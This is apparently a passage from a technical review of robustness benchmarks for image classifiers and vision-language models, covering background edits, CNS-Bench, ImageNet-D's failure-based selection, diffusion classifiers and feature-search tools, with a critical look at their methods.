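When OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its average accuracy across the classes was 23.78 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. The drop varied widely by class. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

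Without a control edit, nobody can tell how much of the 23.78 points comes from the new backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people to rate how well the edits had preserved the main object, and the average rating was 4.86 out of 5. This is good evidence that the objects stayed intact, but people may not notice small texture changes that affect a classifier. If Emu2's redrawing reduced CLIP's accuracy by as much as the control edit did in ImageNet-E, the new backgrounds would account for about 19 points, but the two editors may damage images by very different amounts.

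Redrawing is less likely to explain the differences between classes, since the same editor processed all of them. It is still possible, because recognising a slug or a lizard may depend more on fine texture than recognising a warplane does. The water ouzel is a more convincing case, as Agarwal and colleagues had already found a photograph in which CLIP recognised one from the water around it.

COVAR's images could provide part of the missing control. All 33 classes appear on all 20 backgrounds, so the dataset includes redrawn camels in the desert and redrawn polar bears on snow. Comparing accuracy on those images with accuracy on redrawn camels on snow and redrawn polar bears in the desert would cancel out much of the drop in accuracy caused by redrawing. The published accuracies are averaged over the backgrounds, so they don't show this difference.

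Agarwal and colleagues' method for finding which parts of a picture CLIP used attributed 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds to the background, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. CLIP was wrong on 47.8% of the edited pictures, so it made background-driven errors on about 7.5% of them. If the background's share of errors on the original photographs was 9.1%, the figure they report for ImageNet as a whole, background-driven errors account for roughly 5 points of the 24-point drop in accuracy. But the method can't detect errors caused by the loss of a helpful background, so the background's real contribution could be much larger.

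The wrong answers themselves are another clue. CLIP labelled a barn spider on a beach as a crab, and it often gave answers such as "bullet train" and "freight car" for pictures with railway tracks. Agarwal and colleagues list the most common answers for several backgrounds, but some of these may be correct. For example, "Arabian camel" could top the list for deserts because CLIP recognises the camels there, not because it mistakes other animals for camels.

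The full dataset has 396,000 pictures because each edited picture has 11 further versions, including flips, crops, new viewpoints and smaller objects. When the objects were smaller, the same CLIP model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of background-driven errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies more on the background when the object is small. That is plausible, but the measurement is biased toward this conclusion. They shrink an object by generating more scenery around it, so the picture also contains more background. And because the object covers only a few patches, even a slightly blurred map of what CLIP used will fall mostly outside it.

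### How CNS-Bench makes a gradual change

A replaced background is a yes-or-no change, but snow can be light or heavy. Dünkel and colleagues designed CNS-Bench to measure how a classifier copes as a change gets stronger. They edit generated pictures, not photographs, in five steps:

1. **Match ImageNet.** They use textual inversion to learn a word for each of 100 ImageNet classes, so that the generated pictures look more like ImageNet's.
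2. **Train sliders.** For every class and every shift, they train a LoRA adapter, a small set of adjustments to the generator's parameters. With parameters θ and strength *s*, the adjusted generator uses θ + *s* · θ_LoRA. Training makes a larger *s* move the picture from, say, "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow".
3. **Generate a series.** They start from the same random noise six times, with *s* at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The slider stays off during the first quarter of the denoising, which fixes the layout.
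4. **Filter.** They remove out-of-class images using four measures, two of how well the picture matches a caption and two of how much it still resembles the version at strength zero. A picture goes if it fails two of the four.
5. **Find the failure point.** This is the lowest strength at which the classifier gives the wrong answer:

failure point = min { *s* : *f*(*X*(*s*)) ≠ *c* }

Here *X*(*s*) is the picture at strength *s*, *f* is the classifier and *c* is the correct class. If a classifier recognises a fox at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, its failure point for that picture is 1.5, even if it recognises the fox again at 2.

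The 14 shifts are eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six weather or atmospheric conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). The version at strength zero controls for the effects of the generator, because every comparison is between two generated images. It doesn't control for other things the slider may change along with the intended feature, such as the amount of snow.

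Strong sliders often leave the object hard to recognize. Dünkel and colleagues had people label pictures with snow or a cartoon style, and 29% of those at the highest slider strength no longer clearly showed their class. Their filter for removing such pictures also wrongly removed 12% of the good ones, and a CLIP filter wrongly removed 36%. In a sample of 300 images from the finished benchmark, people found 3 that were out of class.

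The dataset contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated pictures. A series is included only if all six versions pass, so objects that become unrecognisable at high strength are missing at low strength as well. The remaining objects may be the easiest to recognise.

The filter might also favour certain models. It uses CLIP and DINOv2, and the models that lost the least accuracy on the benchmark belong to these two families. They may really be more robust, since both were trained on far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. But a filter that discards pictures CLIP can't match to their class will also discard some that CLIP would have misclassified. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter, which avoids this kind of bias when comparing those models with each other, but not when comparing them with CLIP or DINOv2.

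### Rankings that change with severity

To compare models, Dünkel and colleagues add up the accuracy each model loses over all strengths and divide the total by AlexNet's total, AlexNet being an image network from 2012. A lower score is better. Among five ImageNet-trained models, VMamba scored 0.574, DeiT3 0.610, ConvNeXt 0.686, ResNet-152 0.790 and a standard vision transformer 0.926.

A single score can hide the conditions under which a model fails. The standard transformer did better than the other models when the painting style was faint, but worse when it was strong. ConvNeXt's failures on paintings rose sharply at strength 1.5, while DeiT3's increased gradually. Someone who expects only mild changes might therefore choose a different model from someone who expects severe ones.

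They also report that pre-training without labels improves robustness more than additional labelled data does, with DINOv1 in first place. DINOv1's lead is uncertain, because the detailed results list a loss of only 4 points at the highest strength, while the accuracies beside it imply a loss of 7. Two other models were pre-trained without labels. On the overall score, where lower is better, MoCo-v3 (0.669) beat the model trained on more labelled data (0.722), but MAE (0.732) did slightly worse.

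The strength *s* does not directly measure how much snow a person sees. In a user study, the shift was clearly visible in 24% of the pictures at strength 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. A classifier may therefore stay accurate at strength 1 because most of the pictures have no obvious snow.

Snow and cartoon styles are nuisance shifts, and a model that fails on them doesn't necessarily rely on a spurious feature. For example, CNS-Bench includes Siberian huskies, and a model that has learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them could do better when snow is added. A test would have to remove the snow to expose that shortcut.

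### The comparison with weather photographs

The ResNet-50 from the opening section scored about 95% on generated pictures in mild weather but much lower on OOD-CV's photographs of real weather. On the generated pictures, its accuracy began to fall at strength 2, most steeply in fog. If the main benchmark's visibility figures also apply to these pictures, the weather was obvious in only about half of them at strength 1.5, which may be why accuracy had not fallen yet.

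| Weather in the photograph | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |
| All | 500 | 68.4% |

The fog result is based on 24 photographs, so its standard error is about 10 points. OOD-CV labels its snow, rain and fog photographs only as "weather", and Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them into the three types.

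The "unclear" row gives some support to their suspicion that problems other than weather lower accuracy on the photographs. CLIP couldn't confidently identify snow, rain or fog in this row's photographs, yet the classifier did no better on them than on the photographs with snow. If weather caused most of the errors, accuracy should have been higher where the weather was less obvious. But the row may also include severe weather that CLIP failed to recognise. A set of clear-weather photographs from the same sources would settle the question by showing how much accuracy the classifier loses without snow, rain or fog.

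### Do diffusion models make more robust classifiers?

The evidence on diffusion-based classifiers seems to conflict. A standard classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, *p*(*y* | *x*). A generative classifier learns how probable the image is given each label, *p*(*x* | *y*), and chooses the label that makes *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*) largest. To do this with a diffusion model, researchers add noise to the picture and have the model remove it once for each possible label. When the labels are equally common, they choose

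*ŷ* = argmin over *y* of the average of ‖ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *y*) − ε‖²

Here *x*ₜ is the noisy picture, ε is the added noise, and ε_θ is the model's estimate of that noise. If the model estimates the noise more accurately when given "waterbird" than when given "landbird", it classifies the picture as a waterbird.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers should rely less on shortcuts. A standard classifier can get most training images right from the background alone, and the little error that remains gives it little training signal about the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, so it keeps learning about both the bird and the background. Li et al. trained both kinds of classifier from scratch and tuned them without using group labels. Each pair of scores gives percent accuracy on familiar data, then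 on the worst group or on data from a new source.

| Test | Standard training | Best of three correction methods, second score only | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years, worst region) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |

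Dünkel and colleagues found the opposite on a subset of about 12,000 CNS-Bench pictures with snow or a cartoon style. A diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for a standard vision transformer and 5 for MAE. All three were trained on ImageNet, and the gap widened as the snow or cartoon style got stronger.

Part of the explanation is what each study used for comparison. The ResNets scored only 32.2% on Waterbirds because they had no earlier training. ResNet-50s that first trained on ImageNet, which people normally use, reach roughly 60% to 77% with standard training, so the diffusion classifier's 79.4% is a much smaller improvement over them. The diffusion classifier also had some outside help, because it worked on images compressed by a network that had trained on other images. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced that network with a simple statistical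 method fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%. That is still almost twice the ResNets' score, so the network doesn't account for the whole advantage. On Camelyon, the simple method did slightly better than the network.

But weak comparison models can't fully explain the conflict, because the standard vision transformer that beat the diffusion classifier on CNS-Bench is one of the least robust models on that benchmark.

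The type of shift probably matters more. Waterbirds and CelebA change how often familiar features appear together. The birds and backgrounds look the same as in training, so a model that has learned both can still use the bird. A cartoon style changes the appearance of the object itself, and modelling the whole picture may be a disadvantage when every part looks unfamiliar. Neither study tested this explanation, and the Camelyon results partly contradict it. Slides from a new hospital also look different, yet the diffusion classifier handled them better. But the classifier had trained on slides from three hospitals, so it had already seen some variation in appearance.

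In the theory in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, whether a generative classifier does better depends on how much the real feature varies. In a simplified case, each example has a real feature that follows the label with some random variation, a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and many features that are pure noise. When the real feature varied little (a standard deviation of 0.15), a simple generative method almost ignored the spurious feature and did much better on the minority group than logistic regression, a standard method. When the real feature varied more (0.6), the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and minority examples. This is because it relies most on the features that are most consistent within a class, which are not always the real ones.

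The two studies also used different diffusion models, one trained separately on each small dataset and the other on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite earlier work in which ImageNet-trained diffusion classifiers were unusually robust on ImageNet-A, so diffusion classifiers may still have an advantage when trained on ImageNet. But ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. A fairer test would measure how much accuracy each ImageNet-trained model from the CNS-Bench comparison loses when only the background changes, with a control edit for each picture.

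## Generated images kept because models fail on them

CNS-Bench scores a classifier on every generated image that passes its quality filter. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) added a second filter in *ImageNet-D*. They ran four models on a large pool of images they had generated and kept only the images that all four got wrong.

The practice of selecting test images because models fail on them began with photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, 7,500 pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist that a ResNet-50 misclassified. CounterAnimal uses a milder form of selection, in which a CLIP model's results determined which backgrounds to compare but not which photographs to keep.

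### Building ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. **Choose objects and features.** They took 113 object classes that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet. From Broden, an existing collection of labelled pictures, they took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, 547 features in total.
2. **Generate the pool.** They paired every object with every feature, which gives 61,811 combinations, and turned each pair into a prompt for Stable Diffusion. Examples are a backpack in a wheat field, a knitted backpack and a backpack made of leather.
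3. **Select failures.** They kept an image only if four surrogate models all misclassified it. Three were CLIP models (a ViT-L/14, a version of it for larger images, and a ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.
4. **Check by hand.** Graduate students reviewed the images first. Then 679 paid workers answered two questions about each image in their batch: whether they could recognise the object, and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. Repeated images and images with obvious answers exposed careless workers.

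This left 4,835 images: 3,764 with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials. They probably make up at most 4% of the pool, because Zhang and colleagues also drew 111,098 images from those the surrogates had classified correctly.

Some of the mistakes seem to come from relying on the background. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court as "tennis racket" and a bench in a swimming pool as "swimming trunks".

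The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 25 models in the study. The last five are vision-language models, which answered in a different format.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D | Drop from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 12.6 | 55.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 60.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 42.9 | 22.0 | 40.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 21.9 | 46.1 |
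| LLaVA | 79.3 | 76.0 | 49.7 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 72.0 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 86.8 | 80.0 | 72.9 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 85.8 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 21.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 72.0 | 16.8 |

The paper's main result is the 60-point drop for the ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues also note that models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-D, even though each ObjectNet photograph varies several things and each ImageNet-D image varies only one. But nobody removed the ObjectNet photographs that models got right, so the comparison is little evidence of which changes are harder.

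### What selection does to a score

CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the pool's background images, 94.02% of its texture images and 93.75% of its material images, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs. The model therefore made few errors on unusual backgrounds overall. Its score on ImageNet-D has to be 0%, however, because Zhang and colleagues discarded every image it classified correctly.

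Accuracy on ImageNet-D measures how many of the surrogates' failures a model avoids, so it can differ greatly from accuracy on the pool, which measures how often the model fails overall. Suppose model A is the only surrogate and misclassifies 421 of the 10,000 images in a pool, the same error rate as CLIP ViT-L/14 on the backgrounds. Those 421 images become the test set, so A scores 0% on it but 95.79% on the pool.

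| Model | Missed in the pool | Accuracy on the pool | Missed among A's 421 failures | Accuracy on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 421 | 95.8% | 421 | 0% |
| B | 400 | 96.0% | 200 | 52.5% |
| C | 600 | 94.0% | 150 | 64.4% |

For any other model, the score on the selected set is

accuracy on A's failures = 1 − (images both models miss) / (images A misses)

B is right on 96% of the pool but only about 52% of the selected images. It scores 44 points lower on the selected images only because its errors overlap with A's. If the two models' errors were unrelated, B would miss about 17 of the 421 selected images and still score 96%. C makes 50% more errors than B on the pool, but it beats B on the selected images because fewer of its errors coincide with A's.

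A second surrogate usually lowers the scores further. Suppose it misses 250 of A's 421 failures, including 170 of the 200 that B misses. B then gets 80 of the remaining 250 images right, or 32%, although neither B nor the pool has changed. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, accuracy fell for all three models they had kept out of the selection, though more slowly after the fourth surrogate.

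They also applied their selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the surrogates missed | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

Selecting photographs that models fail on, without changing their backgrounds, lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, compared with a 46-point drop on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures on generated images carry over to new models about as well as failures on photographs do. The table supports this, but it also shows that a drop this large doesn't require unusual backgrounds.

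The headline drops in accuracy compare unselected photographs with selected generated images. The paper also allows two fairer comparisons, which treat both kinds of image the same way, and in both the model did better on the generated images. With no selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 95.79% on generated images and 74.64% on photographs. When both sets were selected, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.90% and 11.09%. This doesn't prove that strange backgrounds are harmless, because ImageNet photographs have problems of their own, such as wrong labels and several objects in one picture. Measuring the backgrounds' effect would require generating the same objects in ordinary settings and comparing accuracy on all the images of both kinds.

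### Wrong labels and other causes of failure

Keeping the images that models fail on also keeps the generator's mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images in the hypothetical pool don't show the intended class, and model A never gives them the intended label. They are 1% of the pool but 24% of A's 421 "failures". Requiring several surrogates to fail doesn't filter them out, because if the generator draws a bowl instead of a ladle, no good classifier would call it a ladle.

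In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in language tests. They filtered four test sets by removing the questions that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 different models. Human annotators disagreed about the answers to an unusually large share of the remaining questions.

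The human check is therefore essential for ImageNet-D. The workers reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of its images. If that means about 9% of the labels are doubtful, a perfect classifier might score only about 91%. Doubtful labels at that rate can't explain scores near 10%, but they matter more for MiniGPT-4, which got 28% of the images wrong. The workers' second question may also let doubtful labels through, because an object that could serve as a ladle may look more like a bowl, and "bowl" would then be a reasonable answer.

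Even when an image is correctly labelled, the intended feature may not have caused the model's failure. The generator might draw a plunger too small or shaped like a racket, and selecting for failures favours those images too. Comparing plungers on badminton courts with plungers in bathrooms, before any selection, would show whether the court raises the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues found that the selected images cluster in certain combinations of object and feature. This could be because some backgrounds mislead the models or because the generator draws some combinations badly.

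### Models related to the surrogates

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied text and code benchmarks that keep a question only if few enough models in a panel solve it. A panel model's answer affects whether a question is kept only when the other models' answers leave it on the borderline. The question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. A model's influence on the selection can therefore never raise its own score, provided the same answers are used for selection and scoring.

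Models whose failures are used to select test items lose points, and the size of this penalty depends on the panel of selecting models. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 points when it had 96. ImageNet-D uses four surrogate models and keeps an image only if all four fail on it, so each of them scores zero.

Filtering a test with some models can also put related models at a disadvantage. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions that its makers filtered with eight models, four of them from the Llama-2 family, and then reviewed. On the older questions that survived, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order had clearly reversed, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. The effect of the filter can't be separated from that of the review. Phang and colleagues likewise found that their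 filtered tests were hardest for models built on the same base as the model used as the filter.

Three of the four surrogate models used to select ImageNet-D's images are CLIP models, so the selection should lower CLIP's scores. Even so, the three other CLIP models scored about 22%, while the 17 ImageNet-trained classifiers scored between 7% and 14%. CLIP's advantage is more believable because it appeared despite the selection, but it could be much larger or smaller on the full pool of generated images.

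Small differences within each group mean much less. Wide ResNet-50, for example, scored 69.1% on ImageNet and 9.3% on ImageNet-D, while the older VGG-16 scored 60.9% and 10.5%. The gap on ImageNet-D is only about 60 images, and Wide ResNet-50 may have lost a few images because it is closely related to one of the surrogates.

Tests selected this way can also become easy quickly, even if models score very low on them at release. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50, the model used to select the images. Weaker models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones soon closed much of the gap. On test sets made without this kind of selection, accuracy dropped less at first, but later models improved slowly.

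### Augmentation and ImageNet-C

Zhang and colleagues tested four methods of altering training images, all known to improve results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of noise, blur and other corruptions. Corruption error is an average relative to AlexNet's, and lower is better.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C corruption error | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
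| Repainted textures (SIN) | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

All four reduced errors on ImageNet-C, but none helped on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like ImageNet-C don't measure real robustness in their setting.

But ImageNet-D is poorly suited to comparing these five networks. A ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates, so the test consists of images that a network of the same design gets wrong. The surrogate must score 0%, so the standard ResNet-50 in the table either is a different copy or was tested differently. The highest and lowest scores, 10.22% and 8.75%, differ by 71 images. This column would not show whether one of the methods had fixed many errors elsewhere in the pool. The methods also mostly change noise, colour and texture, so there was little reason to expect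 them to help with backgrounds.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason to doubt ImageNet-C. Web-scale training data already contain blur, compression and most of ImageNet-C's other corruptions, so these no longer count as a distribution shift for models trained on such data.

### Two answers to choose from

The vision-language models in the study had an easier task than the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues asked each one to identify the main object in an image by choosing between the correct label and one wrong label. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.65% is no better than chance. A classifier that scores 22% is far above chance because it chooses from a long list of classes.

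The format also makes the drops look small. If the ImageNet scores come from the same kind of question, as they seem to, we can rescale them so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − 50) / 50

MiniGPT-4 then falls from 78 to 44, or 34 points instead of 17. LLaVA falls from 59 to about −1, or 59 points instead of 30. Neither set of drops is directly comparable with the classifiers'.

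*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that weak wrong answers inflate multiple-choice scores. ImageNet-D has a different problem, because its wrong answer is the incorrect label that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP ViT-L/14, which is one of the surrogates, so it has to reject the wrong label that its own vision model rated highest. This may be why it scored below chance on textures (40.5%) and materials (36.3%). LLaVA-1.5 uses another surrogate, the ViT-L/14 for larger images. Low scores for these two models are therefore weaker evidence that the failures carry over to unrelated models.

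Zhang and colleagues also note that LLaVA-NeXT did worse than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, although it does better on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. The 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT did do worse on ImageNet-D, scoring 64.8%, but the 13B version scored 72.9%, slightly above LLaVA-1.5, so the result depends on which language model LLaVA-NeXT uses.

### What failure selection is good for

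Failure selection is an efficient way to find rare errors. Someone sampling the pool at random would have to look at about 24 background images to find one that CLIP ViT-L/14 gets wrong. After selection, the model gets every image wrong, and people only need to check that the labels are right. A developer who wants to know whether a model ever mistakes a bench for swimming trunks will learn more from a few hundred such images than from average accuracy over the whole pool.

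The failures also carry over to models that weren't used to select the images. MiniGPT-4, for example, scored 17 points lower on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet. Developers can therefore find likely failures of a model they can't run thousands of times by testing models they already have. But the images don't show how often these failures would occur in ordinary use.

The images that the surrogates got right turned out to be useful for training. Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 further training on ImageNet, and in two of the three runs they added 111,098 extra images:

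| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Generated images the surrogates got right | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Training on the generated images more than tripled the score on ImageNet-D, but on ObjectNet's photographs it scored only 1.3 points higher than training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs. Much of the ImageNet-D gain probably came from learning the generator's style and the particular objects and settings in the pool. That suggests some of the original failures came from unfamiliarity with these and would not occur on photographs.

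### Searching inside a generator

ImageNet-D filters an existing pool of images. A search can instead use a model's answers to choose the next image or question. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for a chosen model's weaknesses without human help. The questions become more complex as training goes on.

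Other searches alter the numbers inside an image generator. *VLTest* (2026) converts a picture into a grid of reusable "visual words" and replaces every occurrence of one word. Before querying the vision-language model, it discards versions in which the correct answer has probably changed.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, built a tool called Detect on StyleGAN, a generator that controls each picture through 9,088 numbers called channels. Many channels affect one visible property, such as the lighting or the eyebrows. To test a classifier that looks for eyeglasses, Detect generates a face and calculates which channels most affect the classifier's score. It changes those channels one at a time, in the direction that lowers the score. A channel counts as influential if

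|*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)| > 0.4 |*F*(*x*)|

where *F*(*x*) is the score before conversion to a probability, *x* is the original face and *x*′ is the changed one. A vision-language model then compares the two faces and judges whether the glasses changed. If they didn't, Detect labels the feature spurious, whether or not it went with glasses in the training data.

An influential channel doesn't always cause an error. For a yes-or-no classifier, a fall in score from 5 to 2.5 passes the threshold, but it lowers the probability assigned to the right answer only from 99.3% to 92.4%, so the classifier still answers correctly.

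Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers with almost the same accuracy on CelebA's eyeglasses label. They trained all the layers of a ResNet-50 on CelebA (99.70%), but only the final layers of a vision transformer called SWAG (99.17%). Among the influential changes they analysed, 21% were irrelevant to glasses for the ResNet-50 (86 of 415) and 67% for SWAG (113 of 168), a difference that ordinary test accuracy doesn't show. The ResNet-50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG to lighting and face width.

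The percentages are less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues analysed only channels that influenced more than one image, which left out about two thirds of SWAG's influential changes but only a quarter of the ResNet-50's. The channels also don't separate features perfectly. Of the 60 channels analysed for SWAG, 39 are classed as relevant and 56 as spurious, so at least 35 are in both groups. Some of the "eyebrow" effects may therefore be small changes to the glasses.

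They then tried to fix the ResNet-50 by retraining its final layer on a mixture of 80% CelebA photographs and 20% generated faces. Accuracy stayed at 0.997 on CelebA but rose from 0.935 to 1.000 on held-out generated faces. Testing on CelebA alone would therefore have shown neither the original weakness nor the improvement.

But the repair result mainly covers faces near the border between "glasses" and "no glasses". Detect makes these faces by changing relevant features until the classifier's answer flips, and the vision-language model then relabels each face. The original score of 0.935 suggests that most of the flips were correct because the glasses had disappeared. The held-back faces also came from the same generator, search and labelling model as the training faces. Testing the repaired classifier on photographs of people with thin or rimless glasses would show whether it had learned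 anything beyond the generator's borderline cases.

Detect takes about 1.3 seconds per face in the glasses test, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry, an earlier tool that changes many channels at once. However, Detect needs a generator that covers the subject well and a vision-language model that can judge the images. Chen and colleagues left out the relevance check for dog breeds because general-purpose models can't reliably tell the breeds apart.

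### Following a failure down a tree of features

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches through descriptions of features instead of a generator's channels. It starts with a safety rule, such as that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane, and 100 images on which the model obeys it. An expert supplies a tree of features that shouldn't matter, like the other vehicle's colour and type. An image editor then makes ten versions of each image, following written instructions to change one feature. A vision-language model compares the edited images on which the tested model fails with the originals and describes what changed, and the next round tests those features more closely.

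When the editor turned the vehicle ahead green, the driving model broke the rule in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue vehicles and 10.5% for trucks. No control edit redraws the vehicle in its original colour, but the blue vehicles partly serve as a control because they went through the same editor. The extra 28 points for green must come from the colour or from something the editor does along with it. The model failed in 25.5% of tests with green trucks, less often than with green vehicles overall, so combining two harmful changes doesn't always raise the failure rate.

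Changing the whole background had larger effects, with the model failing between 64% and 90% of the tests for three other driving rules. It usually failed far fewer when Mozumder and colleagues changed narrower parts of the background, such as the lighting. Editing a whole background changes many things at once, and these tests have no control edit either. On pictures of Mars, a model that detects big rocks failed 2.4% of the tests with added dust storms. Since dust can hide a rock, these failures are better evidence of fragility under a nuisance shift than of reliance on a spurious feature.

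Unlike ImageNet-D, SeFaR reports how many edited images the model handled correctly, which makes it possible to calculate a failure rate. On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the conditions of the rule, and 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. The second figure probably overestimates how often such changes cause failures, because Mozumder and colleagues left out most combinations of rule and feature in which the first round found no failures, including background changes for four of the driving rules. Adding those tests back would lower the average failure rate without changing what the search found about green cars.

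## Tests of models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. People use the same model to read charts, describe streets and identify birds, usually without training it for any of these tasks, which makes the older tests hard to apply. Sagawa and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for in Waterbirds because they had built it into the training images. Like CLIP, vision-language models learn from web-scale collections whose correlations nobody knows. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that labelling every candidate feature in such a collection would be impractical.

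### Older tests on newer models

Researchers can still show the old test images to a new model. *SpurLens* did this with Waterbirds, telling each model which species count as waterbirds and asking whether the picture contained one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
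| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 |

Every model did 13 to 46 points worse on both kinds of bird when the background didn't match. All four groups consist of pasted pictures, so pasting alone can't easily explain why the errors depend on the background. The models had probably learned from the web that waterbirds tend to appear with water. The task may exaggerate how much they depend on this association, because a model that doesn't recognise a guillemot has little besides the background to base its answer on.

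Qwen2-VL mostly avoided the CelebA shortcut of using gender to predict hair colour. It recognised 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, while the classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA scored 41.1% on its worst group. However, Qwen2-VL wrongly called 25% of non-blond women blond, compared with 18% of non-blond men. Some of these may be labelling errors, since the hair colour in many of the disputed photographs is ambiguous even to people.

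*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) updates the older comparison of shape and texture. Its dataset, IllusionBench, contains generated images in which the elements of a scene, such as a medieval village, together form the shape of an object or a logo. People identified about 96% of the shapes, while most of the models tested identified only 10% to 30% and were better at naming the scene. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. A model can also miss a hidden shape without relying on any spurious feature.

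### SpuriVerse starts from a model's errors

Yang, Lee and colleagues didn't try to guess which features mislead vision-language models. They collected errors and worked backwards:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then reviewed these errors and suggested spurious features that might have caused them, which left 1,717 questions. Human annotators accepted 194 and corrected the suggested features where necessary.
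3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without. Stable Diffusion made ten images of each scene.
4. The researchers kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower on the images with the feature.

When asked about the weather, a model may answer that a sunny scene is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella. To confirm the cause, researchers would compare the model's answers for sunny scenes with and without an umbrella.

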